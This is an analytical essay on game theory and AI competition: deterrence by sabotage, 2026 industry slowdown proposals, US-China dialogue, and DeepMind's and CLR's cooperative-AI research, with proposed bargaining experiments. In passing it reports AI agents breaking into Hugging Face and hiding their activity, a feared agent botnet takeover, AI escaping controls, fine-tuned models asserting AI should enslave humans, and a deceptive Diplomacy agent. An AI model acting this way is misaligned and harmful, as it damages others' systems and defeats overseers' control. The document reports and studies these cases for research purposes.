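Events in 2026 make their second test look harder to pass. That September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. If commercial models can do this work, an inspector has to find out what a company is using its models for, which counting data centres will not reveal.

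The third requirement is a promise by whoever gains power not to use it against the others. Making that promise credible is the commitment problem that can lead a declining state to start a preventive war. Verification does not solve it, because inspectors can show what a state has built but not how the state will use it later.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead of trust. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that came close to giving the rival dominance, so no state would try to gain it.

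A small example shows when this could work. Two states, a leader and a follower, divide future influence worth 1, and each gets half if neither tries to dominate. If the leader completes its project, it gets 0.9 and the follower gets 0.1. A successful attack on the project restores the equal split, but the damage lowers the leader's payoff by 0.3. An attack lowers the follower's payoff by 0.15 whether or not it succeeds, and a failed attack leaves the leader unharmed. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds.

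- The follower attacks if 0.5v + 0.1(1 − v) − 0.15 > 0.1, or v > 0.375.
- The leader gives up its project if 0.2v + 0.9(1 − v) < 0.5, or v > 0.57.

When v is above 57 per cent, the threat of attack deters the leader from going ahead. When v is below 37.5 per cent, the follower does not attack and the leader wins. Between these values, the leader goes ahead and the follower attacks, even though both know the odds. At v = 0.5, the leader expects 0.55 and the follower 0.15, so both would prefer to let the leader finish and then divide the influence 0.7 to 0.3. But once the leader had finished, it would have no reason to give the follower more than 0.1.

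Deterrence therefore depends on keeping projects vulnerable, and a leader has a strong incentive to hide or protect its own. Deterrence also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. If progress is gradual, the follower may feel provoked by work that the leader considers ordinary research. Katzke and Futerman add that being able to use cyberattacks and conventional weapons could make a strike more likely, because the attacker may expect to avoid nuclear retaliation. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can still win.

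Threats of sabotage also make inspections harder to accept, since an inspector learns where a data centre is and perhaps how to disable it.

### Competition for computing power and energy

AI systems might compete for an open commons, such as an electricity grid that several data centres overload. They might also compete for a contested prize, such as a site that two systems both want, where whichever takes it can keep the other out. Limiting or pricing use of the grid can protect it, but does not decide who gets the site.

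A shared resource can come under exclusive control. In DeepMind's orchard, this protected part of the resource from overuse but also gave the agents something new to fight over. Legal ownership can prevent overuse without a fight. For example, companies today buy chips and electricity for their AI systems, and courts can enforce the contracts.

Ownership gives less protection against systems that break into other people's computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Two such swarms trying to take over the same machines would be in a contest for a prize. Amodei was responding to an incident in July 2026 in which, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform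 for AI developers, and tried to conceal their activity. Those agents worked together, so the incident does not show how competing swarms would behave.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Amodei's essay, published in September, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Its title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of leading AI companies. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

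Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." But he later added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The rivals thus readily accepted the step that would slow them least, as one would expect in a commons problem, where everyone favours restraint but waits for the others to act.

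Anthropic then slowed down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.) He called the delay very substantial because leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

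A company in a pure Prisoner's Dilemma would not choose to delay, but outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, and warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

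Both companies want rules that bind everyone. In September, Amodei wrote that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. OpenAI's researchers want common safety rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. The companies may not be free to write such rules themselves. According to UA.News, regulators could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. American companies therefore mainly lack an enforceable contract with each other, which a law could provide.

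But a law needs terms, and the companies' proposals differ:

- Amodei wants a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve its successors. He also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and he favours barring companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.
- Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It would rise as safety methods improved. They do not explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

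A waiting period for each model would delay both leaders and followers, while a ceiling would stop whichever company reached it first. A ceiling also needs a common measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. However, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently and that the results are hard to compare.

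Others dispute whether the leading companies should set the terms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect established companies from newcomers, and that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, rejects a slowdown. By contrast, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Some of these disputes are about the size of the risk, but the objection about newcomers is about who would bear the burden of the rules.

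### The United States and China

An American law would not bind China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the leader is nine months ahead and halves its speed while the follower keeps its pace, the follower catches up in 18 months.

Whether that is long enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thought in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a full pause because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that safety requires many years of slower progress, far more than the lead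 allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's plan makes most sense in a Stag Hunt, where a visible pause can persuade a rival that it is safe to hold back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, China would use the time to catch up. Restricting China's access to chips would make the American lead last longer, but it also gives China a reason to see any proposed slowdown as a way of keeping it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development". President Trump rejected the slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Neither reaction settles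 which game the governments think they are playing, since a leader could say these things either because they believed racing is always the better choice or because they wanted the other side to give way first.

After their summit in September, the two governments announced a narrower agreement to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government has to slow its AI development for this. Each gains from a warning that an attack was an accident, much as two drivers both gain from knowing which side of the road to use.

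Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks current relations may not allow much more than these limited results. He told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In bargaining terms, a follower that believes this will reject a deal that freezes its position, and the leader won't agree to one that lets the follower overtake it.

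Verification is a problem even for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, since a rival can learn what an AI system can do from a report on how it escaped its controls.

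## How did DeepMind's cooperation research and the conflict-reduction programme come to differ?

DeepMind's researchers and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started from the same games and drew on much of the same literature. They came to differ because DeepMind wanted agents with the social intelligence to cooperate, while CLR wanted to prevent conflicts between AI systems that could cause extreme suffering. The difference is clearer in the games each group tested than in its stated aims. The groups' 2020 research agendas overlap, and a foundation that grew out of one agenda has since funded work on questions from the other.

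### Two agendas in one year

DeepMind researchers had already trained agents in the games Gathering, Wolfpack, Harvest and Cleanup when Clifton published CLR's agenda in January 2020. Clifton cites several of these studies as signs that machine learning researchers were becoming interested in cooperation.

His own subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wants to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems, or between people who use them, and lists three kinds: destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. He writes that many of these failures can be understood as mutual defection in a social dilemma. But he thinks simple two-by-two games leave out too much of a military crisis, in which both sides have secrets and can negotiate at length,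 so he turns to Fearon and Powell.

The agenda proposes research on six subjects:

- how power over AI might be distributed, and which distributions are safest
- credible commitments
- peaceful ways to bargain
- cooperation between current machine learning systems
- systems that keep a human in the loop
- the foundations of rational choice

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set out the other agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They wrote a first draft in August 2019 and completed the paper in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, including Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel. The first author, Allan Dafoe, was at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI.

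Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers tools such as machine translation as well as artificial agents, and problems from motorway driving to pandemic preparation. Their main complaint was that AI researchers paid too much attention to games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player can gain only if the other loses. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that 10 to 15 per cent of the citations of multi-agent research in machine learning papers were to work on such games, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. They wrote that cooperative AI would "point away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas".

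The later disagreement arose largely because the two sides compared social dilemmas with different things. Researchers who thought the field spent too much time on chess saw social dilemmas as a big step towards real life. CLR compared them with wars and extortion, and found them too simple.

### Different aims, different tests

The table compares the two lines of research as they stood around 2021.

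| | DeepMind's dilemma studies and *Open Problems* | CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Social intelligence and human welfare | Preventing extreme suffering and other catastrophes |
| Main disciplines | Reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems, with biology and the social sciences | Game theory, international relations and decision theory, with machine learning |
| Standard game | Social dilemmas on a grid, such as Harvest and Cleanup | Chicken, unequal versions of Bach or Stravinsky, and bargaining in the shadow of war |
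| Measure of success | The group's total reward, or gains in joint welfare | What separately trained agents get when they meet, and whether they avoid the worst outcomes |
| Who trains the agents | Usually one team trains the whole group | Rival developers train them separately |

In its March 2021 account of its multi-agent work, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls making powerful AI systems more cooperative one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of extreme suffering. It adds that more cooperative systems would be valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future, and mentions the cooperative AI agenda as work done for other reasons.

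The last row of the table has exceptions. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car could communicate well enough with another brand's car for the two to drive close together in a convoy. They also distinguish the perspective of an individual who wants to cooperate from that of a planner who wants to improve results for a whole population. A planner may be able to set rules for everyone, but a developer with one agent has to deal with partners that other people designed.

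The two agendas also treat agents' preferences differently. Dafoe and colleagues take preferences as given. They leave "vertical" problems, between a person and that person's AI, mostly to alignment research and concentrate on "horizontal" problems, between parties whose interests all count. CLR also wants to influence preferences, because an agent that enjoys harming others may not want a good bargain.

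This affects how each group sees competition. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that strong competition between groups may be a valuable way to teach agents to cooperate, because it plausibly drove the major advances in cooperation in biological and cultural evolution. They warn that it may also teach coercion. CLR worries that training that resembles human evolution could make agents value harm for its own sake. It draws several possible reasons from research on people and animals: harming others can punish those who don't do what one wants, show that one is willing to bear costs to win a dispute, weaken competitors, or benefit one's group at the expense of outsiders. A developer who trained agents in competing teams would therefore be following Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion while running a risk that worries CLR.

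### Would better cooperators also be better at threats?

Dafoe and colleagues did consider the causes of war. They cite Fearon and Powell on why rational agents fail to cooperate, and they make commitment one of four capabilities that cooperation requires, alongside understanding, communication and institutions. They also criticise alignment research for giving too little attention to bargaining, trust and credible communication. One of their main examples, preparing for pandemics, is a bargaining problem much like the sea wall, because countries must agree on a fair division of costs when they differ in expected harm and ability to pay.

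The agendas differ more over what commitment does in Chicken. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one drives straight, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. They point out that if one driver can credibly commit to driving straight, the other will swerve and they won't crash. Clifton uses the same commitment as an example of danger, because both drivers have a reason to make it.

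Both are right, since the result depends on how many drivers can commit. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their meetings and their combined payoff averages 1.5. If only one can commit, they never crash and the total rises to 2. If both commit before either can see what the other has done, they always crash and get nothing. Dafoe and colleagues note that commitments are less likely to clash when made one after another, and ask whether contracts that need everyone's consent are safer than commitments that one party can make alone.

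They also devote a section to coercion. Understanding another agent helps one find its weaknesses as well as its needs, just as commitment serves threats as well as promises. They nevertheless propose the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm. They give three arguments:

1. The direct effect of cooperation is to benefit those who cooperate. If most agents become better at it, these benefits will often outweigh the harm to those whom they exclude.
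2. Gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. Gains in cooperative ability add up.
3. Larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, in biological evolution and in human history.

The second argument is weakest when threats are destructive, because a binding threat that meets a binding refusal hurts both sides. Dafoe and colleagues accept that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and point out that nuclear weapons have made the leaders who have them less aggressive towards each other. CLR instead uses the nuclear era to illustrate one cause of conflict, false alarms that lead one side to punish an attack that never happened. Its example is the near miss involving Stanislav Petrov,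 when a Soviet warning system wrongly detected a nuclear launch.

Dafoe, who was lead author on *Open Problems*, had moved to DeepMind by 2021. He co-wrote *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* with Stastny, Clifton and others. That paper, which tested separately trained agents in Bach or Stravinsky, is one of the main criticisms of relying on social dilemmas.

### Did DeepMind's environments match the agenda?

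DeepMind's games Gathering, Wolfpack, Harvest and Cleanup test whether agents can learn what others will do. In some of them, agents can also punish each other, which is a simple form of institution. But the agents cannot make offers, send messages or sign contracts, so Christoffersen and colleagues had to add contracts to Harvest and Cleanup.

DeepMind did look beyond these games. In 2020, a team including Graepel and Yoram Bachrach, who both also co-wrote *Open Problems*, trained agents to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and territory. They used a version in which players cannot talk, so agents could cooperate only through their moves. In 2021, Melting Pot added disputes about which outcome to choose, though only with background agents that no longer learn.

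These environments test commitment the least of the four capabilities. This is less surprising given that Dafoe and colleagues were writing for a whole field. They describe cooperative AI as a bet on where productive conversations lie, and they wanted economists, political scientists and others to take part.

### The case for each choice

Dafoe and colleagues write that a good training environment should make cooperative skills crucial to success, difficult enough to be interesting, learnable and measurable. Social dilemmas meet all four conditions. Bargaining problems are harder to score, because adding up the rewards favours the utilitarian idea of fairness. Measurability was therefore a good reason to begin with social dilemmas, but it became a weaker one in 2021, when Stastny and colleagues introduced a score that avoids this bias.

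The broader agenda also has many more uses, since better cooperation could help with traffic, trade and medicine long before any AI system is powerful enough to start a war. Beginning early makes sense because deployed AI systems may establish conventions that are hard to change. CLR likewise worries that bad bargaining habits could become hard to change.

CLR justified its narrower focus by arguing that the problem is serious, neglected and possibly easier to solve. In 2021 it knew of very little technical work elsewhere on keeping misaligned AI from causing extreme suffering. Research on failures of cooperation between aligned systems was also scarce, though it was attracting more attention. CLR argued that preventing catastrophic conflict alone should be easier than also achieving everything else people want from AI.

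CLR itself raised two objections to this last argument. One was that the best way to prevent catastrophic conflict might be to work on cooperation or alignment in general. The other was that if developers have already failed to align an AI, preventing it from causing conflict may be harder than aligning it would have been. CLR concluded that it was worth finding out whether work aimed specifically at conflict could help, since so few people had tried.

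The conflict-reduction researchers also acknowledged that their results were preliminary. Clifton and Maxime Riché designed a way for agents to cooperate while still learning how the world works. The agents' developers would agree on a welfare function and a set of learning algorithms, and each agent would punish a counterpart that departed from them. Clifton did not think the algorithm had much practical use, but he valued it for showing what developers would have to agree on and for the experience he and Riché gained.

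In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked when technical work on conflict makes a difference, given that capable AI systems might solve many of the problems themselves. Their interest in how spite arises moved the programme further from social dilemmas and bargaining games, and towards the preferences that AI systems learn.

### A foundation with ties to both

In May 2021, Dafoe, Graepel and four co-authors published a commentary on cooperative AI in *Nature*. It announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity to which a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had initially committed $15 million. The foundation described its mission as improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. According to GovAI's summary of the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper led to the foundation's creation. An early page from the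 foundation lists Dafoe and Dario Amodei among its five prospective trustees.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University led by Vincent Conitzer. According to its *Announcements*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research was to provide another $3 million. The laboratory aimed to develop game theory suited to advanced AI agents, which is closer to Clifton's agenda than to DeepMind's gridworlds.

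The Cooperative AI Foundation also gave both groups a place to present their work. Its seminar list for early 2022 includes a talk by Leibo on how to measure and train the abilities behind cooperation and, three weeks later, one by Clifton and Sammy Martin on the motivation for cooperative AI and how to measure progress. The foundation lists Clifton as affiliated with both CLR and the foundation.

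### The agenda of *Foundations of Cooperative AI*

In 2023, Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, who had helped develop surrogate goals at CLR, published an agenda that cites both of the 2020 agendas. They mostly use the Prisoner's Dilemma but begin with a game that supports one of CLR's main claims, that aligning each AI system separately is not enough.

Two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus 4 if its own half is worse or 2 if both halves are equally good. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 10. The other then does best to drop to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small compared with the value of good service, but the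 result is the same. The agents fail even though a good outcome is obvious, so alignment can be insufficient in a social dilemma as well as in a bargaining problem.

The agenda then covers possible solutions, starting with those that also work for people. Playing the same game repeatedly helps, but the resulting cooperation can be fragile. In simulations of players connected by a social network, Conitzer and a colleague found that a small change in conditions could take the players from all cooperating to none cooperating. Solutions discussed later in the agenda, such as reading each other's code, suit software better than people.

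An AI that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself might cooperate because its choice is evidence of what the copy will do, even though it doesn't cause the copy's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is correct. An AI may also be unable to tell whether it is in a real situation or a simulation. Suppose one agent can give another $10, which triples to $30 on the way, and the recipient may then return some of it. A real recipient gains by keeping everything. But if the recipient might be a simulation that the giver is running to decide whether to trust the real one, the recipient has a reason to return $15. Clifton's agenda had covered this kind of problem in its section on decisions that are linked without one causing the other.

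Conitzer and Oesterheld end with equilibrium selection, which they call important and understudied. Agents that cooperate through repetition or by reading each other's code still have to settle on one of many stable outcomes. The bargaining problem that concerns CLR therefore arises even with methods developed to solve social dilemmas.

### Where the two programmes stand now

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* brought members of both groups together in 2025. Its 44 authors include Clifton and Oesterheld, and Hughes, Leibo and Kate Larson, who co-wrote *Open Problems*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary, *New Report*, calls for new ways to evaluate how AI systems behave together, because developers still build and test them in isolation.

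The foundation has since given more attention to coercion and bargaining. It has funded research by Sophia Hatz, a conflict researcher at Uppsala University, on how to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems. Its March 2026 seminar was about safe Pareto improvements, and its November seminar was about how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other. It also continues the more practical side of *Open Problems*, for example with CoopEval, a framework for comparing methods of getting AI agents to cooperate. Graepel, who co-wrote *Open Problems*, has joined its board.

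The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has changed more. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and CLR now concentrates on two subjects, one of which is safe Pareto improvements, for which it is drafting policies to propose to AI companies. CLR's *Research* page presents this work as a continuation of the 2020 agenda. It also lists a 2026 post which argues that the usual assumption that agents play an equilibrium is confused and hinders research on bargaining. The post recommends studying what agents might reasonably believe about each other instead, which departs from the game theory that both 2020 agendas used.

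The other subject is the personas that language models adopt, especially malicious ones. CLR researchers helped discover that training a model to give users insecure code without warning them can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Some of these models asserted that AI should enslave humans. This research does not involve bargaining, but CLR considers malicious personas an especially worrying source of extreme suffering.

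In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also describes unpublished experiments on whether reinforcement learning in zero-sum games makes AI systems spiteful in other settings. Dafoe and colleagues had objected to such games because agents cannot learn to cooperate in them, whereas CLR wants to know whether the games teach agents to harm others. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the experiments.

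## How could experiments test for bargaining breakdown between AI systems?

A test for bargaining breakdown has to let agents fail for the reasons that theory gives, such as secrets about how much a fight would hurt, promises that nobody enforces, and demands that clash. DeepMind's gridworlds leave most of this out, since their agents cannot make offers or conceal what a fight would cost them. A better test would have five features:

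- **Private strength or resolve.** Each agent knows something about its own prospects in a fight that the other does not.
- **Offers and counter-offers.** Agents can propose different divisions, so no single action counts as cooperating.
- **A costly outside option.** Either agent can fight, and fighting leaves both worse off than some available deal.
- **Commitments with a switch.** The experimenter can allow or forbid binding promises and binding demands.
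- **Partners that trained separately.** Agents meet counterparts with which they have had no chance to settle on a convention.

### A minimal environment

One could build all five into a small game in which two agents divide 100 points. An episode would run as follows:

1. The game draws a war cost for each agent, either 10 (a tough agent) or 40 (a soft one), with equal probability. Each agent sees its own cost. A switch reveals both costs to both agents.
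2. If the lock-in switch is on, each agent may bind itself to refuse anything below 60. Neither learns the other's choice until both have decided.
3. One agent proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. In the one-offer version, a refusal starts a war. With several rounds, the agent that refused makes a counter-offer, but each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that the talks collapse into war.
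4. In a war, each agent has an even chance of winning all 100 points, and both pay their costs. A tough agent therefore expects 40 from war and a soft one expects 10.
5. If the contract switch is on, the game pays out the division the agents accepted. If it is off, each agent decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the deal or attack. An agent that attacks alone wins with probability 0.8.

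The talks end at random so that neither agent can exploit a known last turn. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) first set a fixed limit of ten turns and found that one agent could wait until the last moment and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept or get nothing.

Researchers would train many pairs independently, then test each agent in both self-play and cross-play.

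### What to measure and what theory predicts

The simplest measure is the percentage of episodes that end in war. But some wars waste more than others, so a second measure is needed. As in Fearon's model, the surplus from agreeing is the sum of the two war costs: 20 for two tough agents, 50 for a mixed pair and 80 for two soft ones. The share of the surplus lost is

(combined war costs in episodes that ended in war) / (combined war costs in all episodes).

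The third measure is how much this share rises from self-play to cross-play. The table gives predictions for agents that maximise expected points and accept an offer if indifferent.

| Settings | Episodes that end in war | Share of surplus lost |
|---|---|---|
| Visible costs, one offer, contract | 0% | 0% |
| Visible costs, one offer, no contract | At least 75% | At least 60% |
| Private costs, one offer, contract | 25% | 10% |
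| Private costs, several rounds, contract | No single prediction | No single prediction |
| Two soft agents, visible costs, several rounds, contract, lock-in; self-play | 0% | 0% |
| The same in cross-play | 25% | 25% |

With visible costs and a contract, the proposer demands 60 from a tough agent and 90 from a soft one, and the other accepts.

Without a contract, an agent may do better by attacking after the deal. A lone attacker expects 70 points if it is tough and 40 if it is soft. Only 100 points are available, but two tough agents would need 140 and a mixed pair would need 110, so both kinds of pair end up at war. Two soft agents can keep any deal that gives each at least 40, if they trust each other. This version also contains a social dilemma, because if two tough agents agree on 50 each, the choice between keeping the deal and attacking is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

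When costs are private, the proposer faces the gamble described earlier for two states. A tough proposer that demands 90 gets it from a soft agent and fights a tough one. This averages 65, compared with 60 from the safe demand, so it takes the gamble. A soft proposer would average only 50 from the gamble, so it makes the safe demand. War therefore breaks out only when both are tough, in a quarter of all episodes. Only a tenth of the surplus is lost because these wars have the lowest combined costs.

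The outcome is harder to predict when the agents bargain over several rounds. An even split gives each agent 50, more than any agent expects from war, so peace is always possible. But a tough agent may refuse early offers to show that it is tough, and the talks may collapse in the meantime. Researchers would learn the most from an experiment in this setting, because theory does not predict how often talks collapse.

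The lock-in setting resembles the earlier example of two AIs that can be firm or flexible. Suppose the payoffs are the same, except that two soft agents that both lock in expect 10 each instead of nothing. When a first and a second agent train together, they can settle into a pattern in which one always locks in and the other gives way. If each becomes the firm one in half of the training runs, pairing a first agent with a second agent from a different run will produce two firm agents a quarter of the time, even though self-play would show no wars.

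### Telling strategy from incompetence

Agents might also fight because they play badly. The setting with visible costs, one offer and a contract is a control for this. Agents that fight there have not learned the game, and we can learn little about bargaining from their wars in the harder settings.

When costs are private, researchers can also look at which types of agent fight each other. A tough proposer that demands 90 is doing the best it can, even though it sometimes ends up at war, but a soft proposer that makes the same demand loses 10 points on average, so its wars are mistakes. Any war that starts when a soft agent refuses an offer of 15 is also a mistake.

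A more general check is to freeze one agent and train a new one against it. If the new agent earns no more than the original partner did, the original partner was not making a mistake. In cross-play, both agents may have learned the best response to their old partners and still end up in conflict with new ones. Researchers could let such a pair keep learning together. If the conflict soon stops, the agents were merely unfamiliar with each other, but if neither backs down, each is holding out for the other to yield.

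Experimenters can also give each agent the sum of both agents' rewards, which removes the conflict of interest and leaves everything else the same. Agents that still fail to agree have a problem with communication or learning.

Language models are harder to test because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and wording, and ran each version five times. In the scenarios about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. DeepSeek's model often recommended nuclear threats, but 78 per cent of its nuclear answers were to prompts that it also gave non-nuclear answers to, so a single run would have made much of this look like a settled policy.

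Five runs are still few, since a model that starts a war one time in four will start none in five runs about 24 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating runs and shuffling the order of the options, since models may favour an answer because of its position. They do not say how much consistency is enough, and a consistent model is not necessarily peaceful. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

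### Negotiation between learning agents

In 2018, Cao and colleagues, including Joel Leibo and other DeepMind researchers, tested bargaining with offers and private information. In their game, two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knows how much it values each item, but not how much the other agent does. They take turns proposing divisions until one accepts, and both get nothing if they run out of turns. Accepted proposals are binding. In some versions, the agents can also send each other strings of arbitrary symbols, which are not binding.

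The researchers trained self-interested agents, which receive their own rewards, and prosocial agents, which receive the sum of all agents' rewards. The table shows the average total reward as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the agents could send | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 95% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Proposals and symbols | 87% | 92% |

Exchanging symbols did not help self-interested agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol whatever they wanted. Prosocial agents used the same channel to reveal what one of them valued and reached nearly perfect divisions. The self-interested agents therefore failed because their interests conflicted and nothing made their messages credible, not because the channel was too hard to learn.

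Some failures look more like incompetence. In one transcript, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, yet the first agent opened by asking for four strawberries. If its partner had accepted, both would have got nothing, because the game gives no points for impossible proposals. By the fourth turn, the agents had reached a proposal worth 37 points to one and 35 to the other, out of a possible total of 77.

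Both agents in this game get zero if they fail to reach a deal, so neither has a private cost of war, and neither can threaten anything worse than walking away. The agents also trained with the same partners they met in the tests.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020) describes two games, one of which penalizes disagreement. In that game, two agents walk across a grid and claim the squares they step on. If one steps on a square the other has claimed, the episode ends and both get −1. An agent that gave more weight to bad outcomes ended up with a smaller share. This matches bargaining theory, and it means an agent can gain from its partner's aversion to risking breakdown.

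Their other game has a seller and a buyer. The seller knows whether the product is good or bad, but the buyer may not. A bad product is worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer, and a good one is worth 0.4 and 0.6, so both could always gain from a sale. Yet sales became less likely when good and bad products were about equally common.

The payoffs suggest that this failure was strategic. When products are equally likely to be good or bad, a buyer that bids 0.4 gets every product, worth 0.45 on average, and gains 0.05. A buyer that bids 0.1 gets only the bad products but gains 0.2 on each, or 0.1 on average across all products. The lower bid is therefore better for the buyer, even though it loses half the sales. Schmid and colleagues also found that sales recovered as good products became more valuable to the buyer. By the same arithmetic, the higher bid is better once a good product is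 worth more than 0.7 to the buyer.

Neither of these games lets agents exchange messages or choose whether agreements bind them. The Melting Pot tests and the 2021 experiments with Bach or Stravinsky did use unfamiliar partners, but the agents could not make offers.

### Diplomacy with and without messages

The board game Diplomacy involves richer bargaining. Up to seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

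Researchers have built agents for versions of Diplomacy with and without conversation. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that Bakhtin and colleagues reached superhuman performance in 2021 in a version without communication. In 2022, a system that combined a language model with strategic reasoning played the version with messages at a human level. It negotiated impressively but had a troubling tendency to deceive. Comparing the two versions can show the effect of communication, but not of binding contracts, because promises are unenforceable in both.

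Ordinary Diplomacy is also a poor measure of the waste from conflict. Players compete for a fixed number of territories, so one player's loss is another's gain and war doesn't reduce the group's total. The Welfare Diplomacy variant corrects this by rewarding players for disarming. However, players still have no private information about their strength, because everyone can see all the pieces on the board.

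### Simulated crises

Studies of language models in simulated crises come closest to the danger that worries researchers, but most do not isolate bargaining. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries and found that they escalated suddenly, with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame between the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and that their choices shifted with the details of the scenario.

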